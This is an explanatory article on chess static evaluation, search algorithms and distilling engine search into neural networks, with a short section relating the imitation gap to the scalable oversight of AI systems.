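# Learned static evaluators, search-based reference judges and scalable oversight

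## What does it mean to judge a situation without looking ahead?

A static evaluation judges a situation from its present description alone, without working out what might happen next. The term comes from computer chess, where a program must score many positions but can search ahead from only some of them. In a search, the program generates possible continuations, evaluates the positions at the end of them, and uses those values to judge the current position. Search is slow but usually more accurate, so researchers have trained neural networks to predict its result from the position alone. People and trained models do something similar when they supervise AI systems by scoring a piece of work before seeing its consequences.

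### Scoring a position as it stands

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, proposed a function that takes a chess position and returns a number, positive if White stands better and negative if Black does:

score = sum over all features of: weight × (White's count − Black's count)

The features are the pieces of each type, the weak pawns and the legal moves available. Pieces have their usual values of nine for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn. The king is worth 200 so that checkmate outweighs everything else. Each doubled, backward or isolated pawn subtracts half a point from its owner's score, and each legal move adds a tenth of a point. Most of the score therefore comes from material. Shannon described the smaller coefficients as rough estimates and said the principles behind them had only statistical validity.

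A static evaluation can be perfect if the game allows it. In Nim, players take matches from piles. To evaluate a position, one writes the size of each pile in binary and counts the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move loses against correct play. Piles of one, two and three matches (01, 10 and 11) meet this condition, so one can tell that the position is lost without trying any moves. Shannon thought that chess had no such formula and probably never would. In *Playing Chess with Limited Look Ahead*, Maesumi (2020) trained a network as a static evaluator for chess and explained that he added a search because the network could be wildly wrong about a position.

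### Working through a small tree

A search explores a game tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and each reply branches again. The depth of a search is the length of a path in plies, where one ply is a move by one player. In chess, following every path to the end of the game would take too long. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves and that there are 10^120 possible games, and calculated that a machine examining one game per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Programs therefore stop early and apply a static evaluator to the positions where they stop.

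Minimax is the rule for carrying those values back to the root. Where White is to move, the position takes the highest value among its continuations, and where Black is to move, the lowest, since each side picks what suits it best. Suppose that material is level and White can either capture a knight with the queen or make a quiet move. A much simplified tree, three plies deep, might look like this, with material counted from White's side:

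| White's move | Black's reply | White's next move | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes knight | Rook takes queen | Takes a pawn | −5 |
| Queen takes knight | Rook takes queen | Quiet move | −6 |
| Queen takes knight | King steps aside | Queen takes a pawn | +4 |
| Queen takes knight | King steps aside | Queen retreats | +3 |
| Quiet move | Quiet reply | Castles | 0 |
| Quiet move | Quiet reply | Rook moves | 0 |
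| Quiet move | Knight takes pawn | Bishop takes knight | +2 |
| Quiet move | Knight takes pawn | Quiet move | −1 |

Counting material right after White's first move gives +3 if the queen captures the knight and 0 for the quiet move, so a static judge recommends the capture. Searching two plies further reverses that recommendation. If Black's rook takes the queen, White can do no better than −5; if Black's king steps aside, White reaches +4. Black chooses to take the queen, so the capture is worth −5. Black's best reply to the quiet move holds White to 0. Since 0 is larger than −5, White should play the quiet move.

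The material count was accurate at every point, but it misled because it came in the middle of an exchange. Shannon warned that such a score is meaningful only in a "quiescent" position, where no captures or threats are pending. He preferred to follow forcing moves until the position settled rather than add more terms to the formula.

Alpha-beta search reaches the same answer as minimax but evaluates fewer positions. If the program searches the quiet move first, it finds that White can be sure of 0. It then finds that Black can hold White to −5 after the queen's capture, and drops that branch without searching Black's other reply, which could not raise the branch's value above −5. A similar shortcut inside the quiet branch skips one more position, so the program evaluates five positions instead of eight. On large trees, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki, a well-written program may need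 only about the square root of the original number of positions. Stockfish, for many years the leading chess engine, searches in this way.

Monte Carlo tree search runs a fixed number of simulations and explores some moves more than others. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, describe the version in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. At each position in the tree, the program follows the move with the highest sum of two terms. One is the average value of the positions already explored beneath that move. The other is a bonus for seldom-visited moves that are rated highly by a policy network, which predicts which move to choose. When the search reaches a new position, a value network scores how good it is, and the program uses that score to update the averages for the moves that led there.

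### The horizon

Both kinds of search still rely on static evaluations, but apply them further down the tree. What lies beyond the last position examined affects the result only to the extent that the evaluator picks up signs of it. Berliner (1973) named the resulting errors the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*.

The standard example comes from Berliner's doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974). Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop, and the program searches three plies. If the bishop retreats at once, the trap closes within the search and the program registers the loss. If White first pushes a centre pawn, Black spends a move capturing it, and the search ends with the bishop's retreat on the third ply. A final check for captures finds none that wins the bishop, so the program counts it as safe. White has given away a pawn and the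 trap is still there. On the next turn the program sacrifices something else. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and turn a comfortable lead into a hopeless position.

Searching two plies further reveals a threat that takes one move to carry out, but it still misses longer threats. A program can also take an advantage too early because the moves that would gain more extend just beyond its search depth. A deeper search usually judges a position better, but its result is still an estimate unless it reaches the end of the game or positions whose outcome is already certain.

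### The reference judge and its imitator

A good search is still often the best judge available, and when people treat its verdicts as the standard, it is a reference judge. A learned judge is a trained model whose scores stand in for those of a reference judge or a human. Distillation is training one model to reproduce the outputs of a slower or larger process. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) give a clear example in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds per move estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from ten million human games. They then trained networks to predict those estimates from a text description of the board. The imitation gap is any difference that remains between a learned judge and its reference judge, in verdicts or in playing results.

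Chess players measure differences in strength on the Elo scale. If one player's rating exceeds another's by D points, the stronger player's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), with a draw counting half. In the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, their largest network rated 2299 and its reference judge 2711, so the reference should score roughly 91 points in a hundred games against the network. *PAWN* (2026) puts the original Stockfish at about 2747 and Stockfish 18 at 3692, which gives the older program an expected score of less than half a point in a hundred games.

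Ratings have meaning only within a pool of opponents. The same network was rated 2299 against other programs on the chess site Lichess and 2895 against humans there. This may be partly because humans resign lost positions while programs play on, which gives the network more chances to spoil a win.

A neural network evaluator is static if it takes only the present position as input and runs no explicit procedure to generate continuations. Its internal computation may still use information about future steps, which is lookahead in a wider sense. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined Leela's policy network running without search. In positions where it found a single best line, they could predict the best move two turns ahead from its internal activity with 92 per cent accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned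 look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though the extent varies greatly with the position. A judge that runs no search may therefore still have some foresight, but its users cannot inspect this as they could a list of variations.

A network can also agree with the reference judge and still be wrong. Ruoss and colleagues tested Stockfish with 1.5 seconds for the whole board, instead of the 50 milliseconds per legal move used to label the training data. The total time was about the same, but Stockfish rated 2935, about 224 points higher than the version that produced the labels. A network that matched those labels perfectly would therefore have reproduced the weaker version's judgments.

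Evaluations of endgames can be checked independently. Every chess position has a minimax value, which is its result under perfect play: a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) points out that neither humans nor engines can determine this value for most positions, but that endgame tablebases record it exactly when few enough pieces remain. The published tables now cover up to seven pieces. Even a strong engine can't guarantee the correct value when its time is limited.

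Haque and colleagues used these tables to count Leela's mistakes, meaning moves that turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. In about 2.06 million positions with a king and queen on each side, the strong policy network alone made 3,075 mistakes, and a search of 400 simulations cut them to 36. In 4.73 million positions with a king and pawn on each side, the search cut mistakes from 20,884 to 423. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, likewise found that a search of up to 400 positions removed many of the errors that the two engines' networks made alone. These results justify using the search as the reference, at least on average.

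Search is not a reliable reference judge in every position. In one position that Haque and colleagues examined, the policy network narrowly ranks the winning pawn move first. With up to 1,600 simulations, the search instead picks a king move that only draws, because the value network overrates the position after it. The search settles on the winning move only from about 2,700 simulations. Grading the network by its agreement with the 1,600-simulation search would therefore mark a correct answer wrong.

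### From chess positions to AI oversight

Scalable oversight is the effort to supervise AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot reliably judge without help. Developers train and monitor these systems partly by using scores given to their output by people or by models trained to imitate people. As the work grows longer and more specialised, much of what makes it good or bad shows up only later. A code change can look tidy and pass its tests, but fail when another part of the program calls the new function with an empty list. A step in a proof can look sound but leave out a case that matters twenty lines later. A plan can be made up of sensible steps but spend money in its second week that it needs in its fifth.

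An overseer who scores such work on sight judges it as a static evaluator judges a position. The overseer relies on features that usually accompany good outcomes, as extra material usually accompanies winning, without following what happens next to see whether the outcome is good this time.

Checking a move can take much less search than finding it, but it still requires some. This limits the usual reply that overseers only have to check work, not produce it. Berliner discusses a 19-ply combination that opens with a queen sacrifice. He argues that working through the main line is fairly simple because it has few branches, and that the difficulty lies in conceiving of it. With 30 legal moves at every turn, a full search of four plies ends in 810,000 positions. If the checker is given a complete plan for White, with an answer to each Black reply, there are only 900 to examine. Berliner held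 that one can seldom establish that a move is correct from its properties alone, so he wanted search for verification even though he objected to using it for discovery. An overseer who looks at the proposed move without following any of the replies has therefore not verified it.

Oversight differs from chess, mostly in ways that make it harder. Overseers can search by running tests or simulating a plan, though this takes effort. But they have no rulebook from which to work out the possible consequences of a business plan, and no tablebase to check their verdict against afterwards. Outside games, the reference judge is often a panel of experts who have more time but can also be mistaken. Proposals such as amplification, in which AI assistants help the overseer work through parts of a question, and debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge, are meant to supply some of the missing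 search.

How closely can a judge that evaluates only the present situation match the verdicts of one that searches ahead? What happens to the remaining difference when developers optimise other systems against the judge that doesn't search? If the difference persists, how far can people rely on such judges to oversee AI systems when they cannot trace the consequences of those systems' work?

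## How is the result of a search trained into a network?

To train a network to imitate a search, developers run the search on many positions and record what it found in each. The record may be a score, the best move, or the number of simulations the search ran for each move. The network receives only the position, and a training program adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until that output is close to the record. What the network learns depends on what the developers record and where they get their positions.

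### Learning from search scores

The simplest method trains an evaluator to predict the score that a search returns. *Bootstrapping from Game Tree Search* (Veness, Silver and colleagues, 2009) explains why this should help. If a new evaluator matched the result of searching D plies with the old one, then searching k plies with the new evaluator would be equivalent to searching k + D plies with the old one.

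Their chess program, Meep, scored a position by adding up 1,812 weighted features, much as Shannon's formula does with a handful. The weights started as small random numbers, and the program played against itself. After each search it corrected every weight by this rule:

change in weight = step size × (search value − static score) × value of the feature

The rule reduces the squared error between the static score and the search value. It treats the search value as fixed, so only the static score changes.

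The small tree in the previous section, where White can capture a knight or make a quiet move, gives an idea of how much one search has to offer. If the static score is the material count, the corrections are:

| Position | Material now | Value by search | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen has taken knight | +3 | −5 | −8 |
| Queen has taken knight, rook has taken queen | −6 | −5 | +1 |
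| Queen has taken knight, king has stepped aside | +3 | +4 | +1 |
| Quiet move | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quiet move, quiet reply | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quiet move, knight has taken pawn | −1 | +2 | +3 |

One version of the method, RootStrap, corrects only the score of the position where the search began. It would learn nothing here, because the material count and the search both score that position 0. TreeStrap corrects the score of every position inside the tree, including the one after the capture, where the material count is eight points too high. Suppose one feature has the value 1 whenever a black rook attacks White's queen. With a step size of 0.01, its weight would fall by 0.08. The weights of the other features present would shift too, including the one for the extra knight, so it takes many positions to separate the features that predict a lower score from those that were present by chance.

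Alpha-beta search complicates this because it does not compute the exact value of a branch it drops. In the example, it establishes only that the capture is worth −5 or less. TreeStrap then lowers the static score if it is above −5 and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

In a tournament of about 16,000 games, with the untrained program's rating set at 250, the best version trained by RootStrap reached 1362 and the best trained by TreeStrap reached 2157, both using alpha-beta. TreeStrap gets more corrections from each search, and its training positions are more like those the evaluator must judge during a search. A search tree contains many strange moves that rarely occur in real games. An evaluator trained only on game positions can misjudge the results of such moves, and its errors then pass up the tree and affect the final choice. TreeStrap with plain minimax reached only 1807. Its values were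 exact, but alpha-beta searched deeper in the same time, and the extra depth outweighed the lost precision.

### Stockfish's fast network

Stockfish now uses a neural network in place of a weighted list of features. *Feature set analysis for chess NNUE networks* (Lombardo, 2024) explains the design, which Yu Nasu introduced in 2018 for shogi, or Japanese chess. NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network". The network's input marks which piece stands on which square. A move changes only a few of these entries, so the program adjusts the sums in the first layer instead of recomputing them from scratch. The remaining layers are small and use integer arithmetic.

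The network has to be fast because the search calls it often. A larger network is slower, so it must predict well enough to make up for the positions that the search no longer has time to examine. According to Stockfish's documentation, quoted in a Lichess forum thread, using the network roughly halves the number of positions searched per second, but the engine still plays much better with it. In August 2023, the developers removed the old handwritten evaluation, which was about 250 Elo weaker.

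The same documentation describes the training data as evaluations from searches of moderate depth. Lombardo used the dataset from the first training stage of Stockfish 16.1's main network. Stockfish produced it by playing games from a variety of openings and examining 5,000 positions for each move. This yielded 48.4 billion positions, each with a score and a best move. Later stages use data from Leela, which take more computation to produce but contain better evaluations. According to Ruoss and colleagues, the network in Stockfish 16 learned from an earlier Stockfish that relied on human chess heuristics. Errors in that older evaluation can therefore carry over into the labels.

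Lombardo discarded training positions in which there was a check or the best move was a capture. His engine follows captures until the position is quiet before it calls the network, so the network seldom has to score a position in the middle of an exchange. In effect, he applied Shannon's warning about quiescence to the training data. Without that search, the network has little basis for scoring an unsettled position.

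Before comparing the network's score with the search's, Lombardo converted both to win rates with an S-shaped curve. Raising the score from 50 to 550 changes the win rate by more than 30 percentage points, but raising it from 7,500 to 8,000 changes it by less than one, so errors count most when the game is still undecided. He also describes, but did not use, a target that mixes the search's estimate with the result of the game. If the search estimates White's chance of winning at 60 per cent and White then loses, a mixture of three parts search to one part result gives a target of 45 per cent.

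### A loop between search and network

A network trained on a fixed engine's scores can't be expected to do much better than the engine. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, proposed a method called expert iteration, in which the search improves along with the network:

1. The current network plays against itself, and the program samples positions from the games.
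2. In each position, a tree search uses the network as a guide and finds better moves than the network would choose alone.
3. The program trains a new network to predict the search's choices.
4. The new network guides the next round of searches.

Each round can improve the network by at most the difference in strength between the search and the network that guides it, and by less if the new network imitates the search poorly. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classifies the method as a form of approximate policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning technique, in which each improvement comes from planning several moves ahead instead of one. Amplification has a similar loop, with an overseer and AI assistants in place of the tree search.

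Anthony and colleagues tested the method on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The network halved the speed of the search, but the guided search won 97 per cent of its games against the unguided one. An unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56 per cent against the same opponent.

DeepMind's AlphaZero uses the same kind of loop. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it trains a single network to output a probability, p, for each move and an expected result, v, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. The program plays against itself, running a Monte Carlo tree search before every move. Each game provides training targets for both outputs.

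The policy target comes from the visit counts, which record how many simulations tried each move. If a search of 800 simulations tries three moves 500, 200 and 100 times, the target, π, is 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. The value target, z, is the result of the game: −1, 0 or +1. The training program then reduces this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − sum over moves of π × log p + c × (sum of squared weights)

The first term is the squared error of the value. The second, called cross-entropy, is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search's shares. The third, scaled by the constant c, discourages large weights.

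Suppose the network had given the three moves probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, while the search gave the first move the highest probability. The cross-entropy is about 1.17, and it would be 0.90 if the network matched the search exactly. The training step raises the first move's score, lowers the second's and raises the third's, in proportion to the differences of 0.325, 0.35 and 0.025 between the network's probabilities and the search's. The next search then starts with a higher probability for the first move.

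The policy output learns to imitate what the search did in a position, while the value output learns to predict how the game will end if both sides keep searching before each move. The search therefore affects the value target only through the play that follows. The rules of the game determine the final result, so an evaluator's mistakes do not directly become labels, whereas they can when a network is trained on search scores.

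Game results are noisy, however. To add variety to its training games, the program picks some moves at random, with probabilities proportional to their visit counts. *Diversifying AI* (2023) describes a version that does this for the first 30 moves, so a good early position may be labelled a loss because of a later mistake. Independent results are also scarce. A game with 80 positions provides 80 policy targets but only one result, which all the positions share. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) notes that this scarcity can slow value learning, and therefore the improvement of the search.

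Anthony and colleagues had the same problem in Hex. They estimated that a value network needs more than 100,000 independent games to avoid severe overfitting, and playing that many with search would have taken too much computing. They instead let the network play the games alone and used the results to approximate those of games played with search. Search takes up most of the computing in this kind of training. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised processors to generate games and 64 to train the networks.

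Leela's developers still use these targets with one change. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network whose policy output learns the distribution of simulations from self-play games and whose value output gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss.

### Labelling positions with an engine

Developers who already have a strong engine can skip the loop and have it annotate a fixed collection of positions. Ruoss and colleagues, who did this with Stockfish 16, compared three kinds of label:

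- A state value is the chance of winning from the position.
- An action value is the chance of winning after a particular legal move.
- A best-move label names the move with the highest action value and nothing else.

Stockfish reports its scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and the researchers converted them with a formula used on Lichess:

win chance = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

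For a score of +100, the exponential is about 0.692, and 100 / 1.692 gives a win chance of 59.1 per cent. A score of +1,000 gives 97.5 per cent and +1,100 gives 98.3 per cent, so an extra pawn barely changes the win chance once the game is nearly won.

The conversion also discards the length of a forced mate. Stockfish reports the number of moves, but the researchers recorded every such win as 100 per cent. Training therefore didn't teach the network to prefer a mate in three to a mate in five. It sometimes switched between winning plans and risked losing the win, so the researchers had to use Stockfish to choose among the top moves when all of them looked certain to win.

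A position with 30 legal moves has one state value, one best move and 30 action values. From ten million games, Stockfish produced about 530 million state values and 15.3 billion action values, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor. When the networks were trained on the same number of games, the action-value network was the strongest, 235 Elo ahead of the state-value network. When each was trained on 40 million labels, that lead disappeared, but the best-move network was still about 250 Elo behind the other two.

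Ruoss and colleagues suspect that best-move labels do worse because they leave out how good the other moves were. They did not test this, but Anthony and colleagues had compared two similar targets in Hex. One network learned only the move that the search chose, and the other learned the share of simulations that each move received. The first failed to predict the search's move 47.0 per cent of the time and the second 47.7 per cent, yet the second was 50 Elo stronger. Training on shares penalises a network slightly for confusing two moves that the search rated about equally, and heavily for choosing a move that the search dismissed. The network's mistakes are therefore less serious, a difference that the error rate does not measure.

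### When two positions look the same

Suppose a network can't distinguish two positions because it has not learned to detect the detail that separates them. A search values one at 90 per cent and the other at 10 per cent. If the network predicts 90 per cent for both, its squared errors are 0 and 0.64. If it predicts 50 per cent for both, they are 0.16 and 0.16, for a total of 0.32 instead of 0.64. Training on squared error therefore leads it to predict 50 per cent for both positions, although neither is close to even.

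The same averaging hides rare exceptions. If nine such positions out of ten are worth 90 per cent and the tenth is worth 10, squared error leads to an answer of 82. Lombardo's loss, which follows Stockfish's training program, raises the error to the power of 2.6 instead of 2 and so penalises large errors more heavily. It would lower the answer to about 74, which is closer to the tenth position's value but less accurate for the other nine.

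A network can also be trained to predict a distribution. Ruoss and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 100 per cent into 128 equal bins and had the network assign a probability to each. In the example with two positions, the loss is lowest when the network puts half its probability near 10 per cent and half near 90. The average is still 50, but a user can tell from the two peaks that the position is probably either very good or very bad. Leela's win, draw and loss outputs preserve a similar distinction. A dead draw and a position that White wins half the time and loses half the time both have an expected result of 0, but their three probabilities differ.

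Ordinary classification treats bins as unrelated categories, so it penalises a prediction in the neighbouring bin as much as one at the far end. HL-Gauss avoids this by spreading each label over nearby bins with a narrow bell curve. In the researchers' tests, a small network trained this way chose the engine's best move in 61.8 per cent of positions, compared with 61.9 for ordinary classification and 58.9 for squared error. It solved 82.0 per cent of puzzles, compared with 80.6 and 80.8 respectively. The gains are modest and did not come from using the two peaks, because the program reduced each distribution to its average before choosing a move. Using the peaks would require another rule, such as searching a position when the network's distribution is widely spread.

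### Training on search and playing without it

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) identifies two mismatches that arise when a network learns from a search and then has to play on its own.

The first is that visit counts, the training target, are a noisy guide to the best move for a player who doesn't search. The search gives a bonus to seldom-visited moves, so several moves can end up with large shares of the visits even when only one of them wins. A share of 0.25 means that a quarter of the visits went to that move, not that it has a one-in-four chance of winning. Miłosz and colleagues found that Leela's network ranked the correct move second in 71 per cent of the puzzles it failed. This does little harm when the network guides a search, which will probably try the second move too, but a player who always takes the network's first choice gets the puzzle wrong.

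Some moves are also good only for a player who can follow them up. Suppose a sacrifice wins 70 per cent of games if a search finds the continuation, but 45 per cent if the network plays on alone, while a quiet move wins 60 per cent with the search and 55 per cent without it. A search would favour the sacrifice, and a network trained to copy it would learn to choose the move that is worse when it plays alone. But a judge whose task is to predict the search's verdict should still prefer the sacrifice.

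The second mismatch is in the positions. Leela's training games were played with search. A network playing without search makes mistakes that search would have avoided and reaches positions that are rare in its training data. It is likely to judge those positions less accurately, so it makes further mistakes. Researchers in imitation learning call this covariate shift. Ruoss and colleagues give a rough idea of how much worse a network can play in unfamiliar positions. Their smallest network had a Lichess rating of 2054 at ordinary chess but 1539 at Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces at the start. Ratings for two variants are not strictly comparable, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 515-point difference.

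By contrast, a network used inside a search must score the strange positions that fill a search tree, even if no sensible player would reach them, as Veness and colleagues found with Meep. A training set that suits one use may therefore suit the other badly.

One remedy is to sample positions from the network's own games, label them by running the search, and add them to the training data. Anthony and colleagues did this with a procedure called DAgger, and three further batches of 100,000 positions made the network 120 Elo stronger. The new batches also quadrupled the amount of data, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from better-chosen positions.

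Miłosz and colleagues tackled both mismatches by further training Leela's network on games it played against itself without search, rewarding it for wins. A penalty kept it from abandoning moves that the original network rated highly. Without such a penalty, its play converged on a single sequence of moves. With the penalty, about two thousand training steps raised the network's accuracy on 100,000 puzzles from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, and on mates in four moves from 77 to 81 per cent. Its playing strength stayed level or rose slightly. Another copy, trained only on puzzles, improved most at tactics but lost about 260 Elo in actual play.

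## How closely does a network match the search it was trained on?

The most direct way to measure an imitation gap is to enter the network and its reference judge in the same tournament. Ruoss and colleagues did this in 2024, in the first large test of how much of a chess search a network can reproduce. They used ChessBench, their collection of games labelled by Stockfish 16. Their best network solves nearly as many puzzles as Stockfish but loses heavily to it in full games. Networks have improved since then, but engines that search are still well ahead.

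### The ChessBench tournament

The researchers trained networks with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters, or adjustable weights. The program plays the move with the highest predicted action value. Each pair of the eleven players played 400 games, starting from a range of standard openings. The players also attempted 10,000 Lichess puzzles, which counted as solved only if every move matched the published solution. Only 1.3 per cent of the puzzle positions appear in the training data, so memorisation can't explain the results.

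| Player | Search before moving | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChessBench network, 9 million parameters | None | 2025 | 88.9% |
| ChessBench network, 136 million parameters | None | 2259 | 94.5% |
| ChessBench network, 270 million parameters | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move (the reference judge) | Full | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | Full | 2935 | 100.0% |
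| AlphaZero, policy network | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | One ply | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Full | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network | One ply | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Full | 2858 | 99.6% |

The largest network is rated 412 points below its reference judge, so it should score only about 8.5 points in a hundred games against it. Yet its success rate on puzzles is only 4.4 percentage points lower. Both can be true because a game gives a player many chances to go wrong. If a player makes a losing mistake on one move in 50, a game of 40 moves has about a 55 per cent chance of containing at least one. Chess masters who examined the network's games found that in most of its losses to other programs, a single tactical blunder decided the game. In one game, its bishop took a pawn at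 the edge of the board and White won the bishop by advancing another pawn.

The size of the gap depends on which search the network is compared with. Against Stockfish with 1.5 seconds for the whole position, the network's expected score falls to about 2.5 points in a hundred games. But slower, more accurate labels might not have made the network stronger. When the researchers trained 9-million-parameter networks on labels that took Stockfish 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 seconds each, puzzle accuracy stayed between 83.3 and 85.4 per cent and was lowest with the longest searches. At that size, the network's own errors seem to matter more than errors in the labels.

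Part of the gap may come from missing move history rather than from search. A player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, but the ChessBench networks receive only the current position, while Stockfish also receives the earlier moves. The program partly compensates by setting a move's win chance to 50 per cent if it would produce a position for the third time, but the network still cannot plan ahead to avoid this. The researchers did not measure how much this weakens its play. *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) describes a similar network, trained without move history, that drew 5 per cent of its tournament games against weakened versions of Stockfish. Turning all of those draws into wins would add only 2.5 points per hundred games, so repetition explains little of the gap at that level.

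Ruoss and colleagues call their network's play grandmaster level because of its rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which came from 174 blitz games, where each player has only a few minutes. Miłosz and colleagues avoid the term because online ratings run well above those from games played in person, and because nobody has tested these networks at slow time controls. The Lichess rating also can't be used to measure the imitation gap, since the reference judge has no rating in that pool.

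### Agreement move by move

Ruoss and colleagues also measured how often the network agrees with the reference judge, but published these figures only for 9-million-parameter networks trained on a million games. The network trained on action values chose the same best move as the reference judge in 63.0 per cent of test positions.

This figure overstates the disagreement. When several moves tie for the highest value, the researchers' program arbitrarily picks one as the best and counts the others as mistakes. Stockfish's values are also slightly inconsistent, because it keeps some results from the moves it has just examined, so the moves it scores first get less accurate values. Monroe and colleagues similarly point out that no network trained on Leela's games could reach 100 per cent, because Leela's self-play is partly random and some positions have several best moves. Ruoss and colleagues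 do not report how often Stockfish would choose the same move on a second run, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 37 per cent is error by the network.

Another measure, Kendall's rank correlation, compares how the network and the reference order all the legal moves:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's rank correlation runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one, and the network scored 0.259. A position with 30 legal moves has 435 pairs of moves. If there are no ties, this score means the network orders about 274 pairs as the reference does and 161 the other way round. Guessing would match the reference on about half of them.

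This is a weak match, but it probably harms play less than one would expect from the number. Most legal moves in a typical position are poor, so many pairs consist of two moves that are about equally bad, and putting those in the wrong order rarely changes which move the program plays. Such errors would matter more for a judge that had to rank mediocre options against one another.

Mészáros and colleagues allowed for near ties by checking whether their network's move was among the engine's several best. The network has 270 million parameters and learned from ChessBench's best-move labels. The engine was Stockfish 17 searching to a depth of 20, a stronger judge than the one that produced the labels. In ordinary test positions, the network chose Stockfish's first choice 56.3 per cent of the time, one of its top three moves 79.5 per cent and one of its top ten 94.2 per cent. Near ties therefore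 account for many of the disagreements, but in roughly one position in 17 the network's move was outside the top ten.

One game the masters examined shows how the network and Stockfish can disagree. The ChessBench network, playing Black, gave a high value to capturing a knight with a rook and rated Black's position as better. Stockfish rated White's position as better and recommended a knight move. The network captured, and White took the rook. By Black's next turn, the network's estimate had reversed to match Stockfish's. Black took a second knight, but White's queen then gave a check that also attacked the capturing piece, and won it. The masters thought Stockfish had been right, although the network went on to win the game. A search of only two plies that scored its final positions with the same network would have taken the network's reversed estimate into account before the capture.

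### Larger and deeper networks

Increasing the network from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 Elo, and going from 136 to 270 million added another 40. If every further doubling also added 40 points, the network would need about ten more doublings, or roughly a thousand times as many parameters, to match its reference judge. That extrapolation is very uncertain because each rating has a margin of about 15 points, and the increase from 136 to 270 million added 143 points against other programs on Lichess. The largest network also has 16 layers, while the 136-million-parameter network has 8, so the comparison doesn't separate size from depth. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether further scaling would close the gap.

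Larger networks also need more data. With labels from only 10,000 games, networks of 7 million parameters or more overfitted, getting better on the training positions but worse on new ones. This stopped with 100,000 games, and accuracy rose further with a million. The researchers had removed duplicates from the training data, so the network saw each position equally often. When they instead drew positions as often as they occur in human games, common openings took up much of the training, and puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3 to 49.9 per cent.

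Depth is of particular interest because a network might be able to carry out successive steps of a calculation in successive layers. The researchers varied the number of layers and narrowed the deeper networks to keep the number of parameters constant:

| Layers | Same best move as the reference | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.5% | 54.7% |
| 4 | 44.3% | 40.5% |
| 8 | 60.7% | 79.5% |
| 16 | 61.6% | 81.3% |
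| 32 | 61.2% | 79.5% |

The gains stop at about 16 layers, but the 32-layer network also had to be the narrowest, so extra depth may still help. The four-layer network did worse than the two-layer one, which suggests that results can vary considerably between training runs and that small differences in the table mean little.

### The same network with and without search

Stockfish differs from the ChessBench networks in more than its use of search. For example, it has its own evaluation network, with a different design and training. Leela and AlphaZero allow a cleaner comparison, because each can play using the same network with or without search.

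Leela was rated 2418 when it relied on its value network and 2858 with 400 simulations. That 440-point difference gives the value network an expected score of about 7.4 points in 100 games against the full program. For AlphaZero, the difference was 478 points. Adding search to an already strong network therefore raised its rating by roughly the gap between the ChessBench network and Stockfish.

The value network's rating includes one ply of search, because the program tries each legal move and has the network score the resulting position. The policy network, which chooses a move directly from the current position, rated 126 points lower for Leela and 215 lower for AlphaZero. The extra ply may explain some of this difference, but the two outputs were also trained on different targets. Leela's 440-point gap does not strictly measure how closely the network imitates search, since its value network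 was trained to predict the results of games played with search rather than the search's evaluations.

People accept weaker judgments from a network mainly because it is fast. On the researchers' hardware, the 270-million-parameter network took 57 milliseconds per position on average, and the reference judge took 1,525. But the speed advantage depends on the set-up. Leela needed about 117 milliseconds to score every legal move with its value network, because the program scored them one after another, and 116 milliseconds to run a search of 400 simulations.

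### Stronger networks since 2024

Monroe and colleagues trained a 191-million-parameter network with their Chessformer design, which represents each of the 64 squares separately and adjusts how strongly the squares influence one another based on the position. They trained it on Leela's self-play games, in which a 100-million-parameter network searched 600 positions per move. To rate their network on the ChessBench scale, they ran a new tournament and fixed the rating of ChessBench's largest network at 2299.

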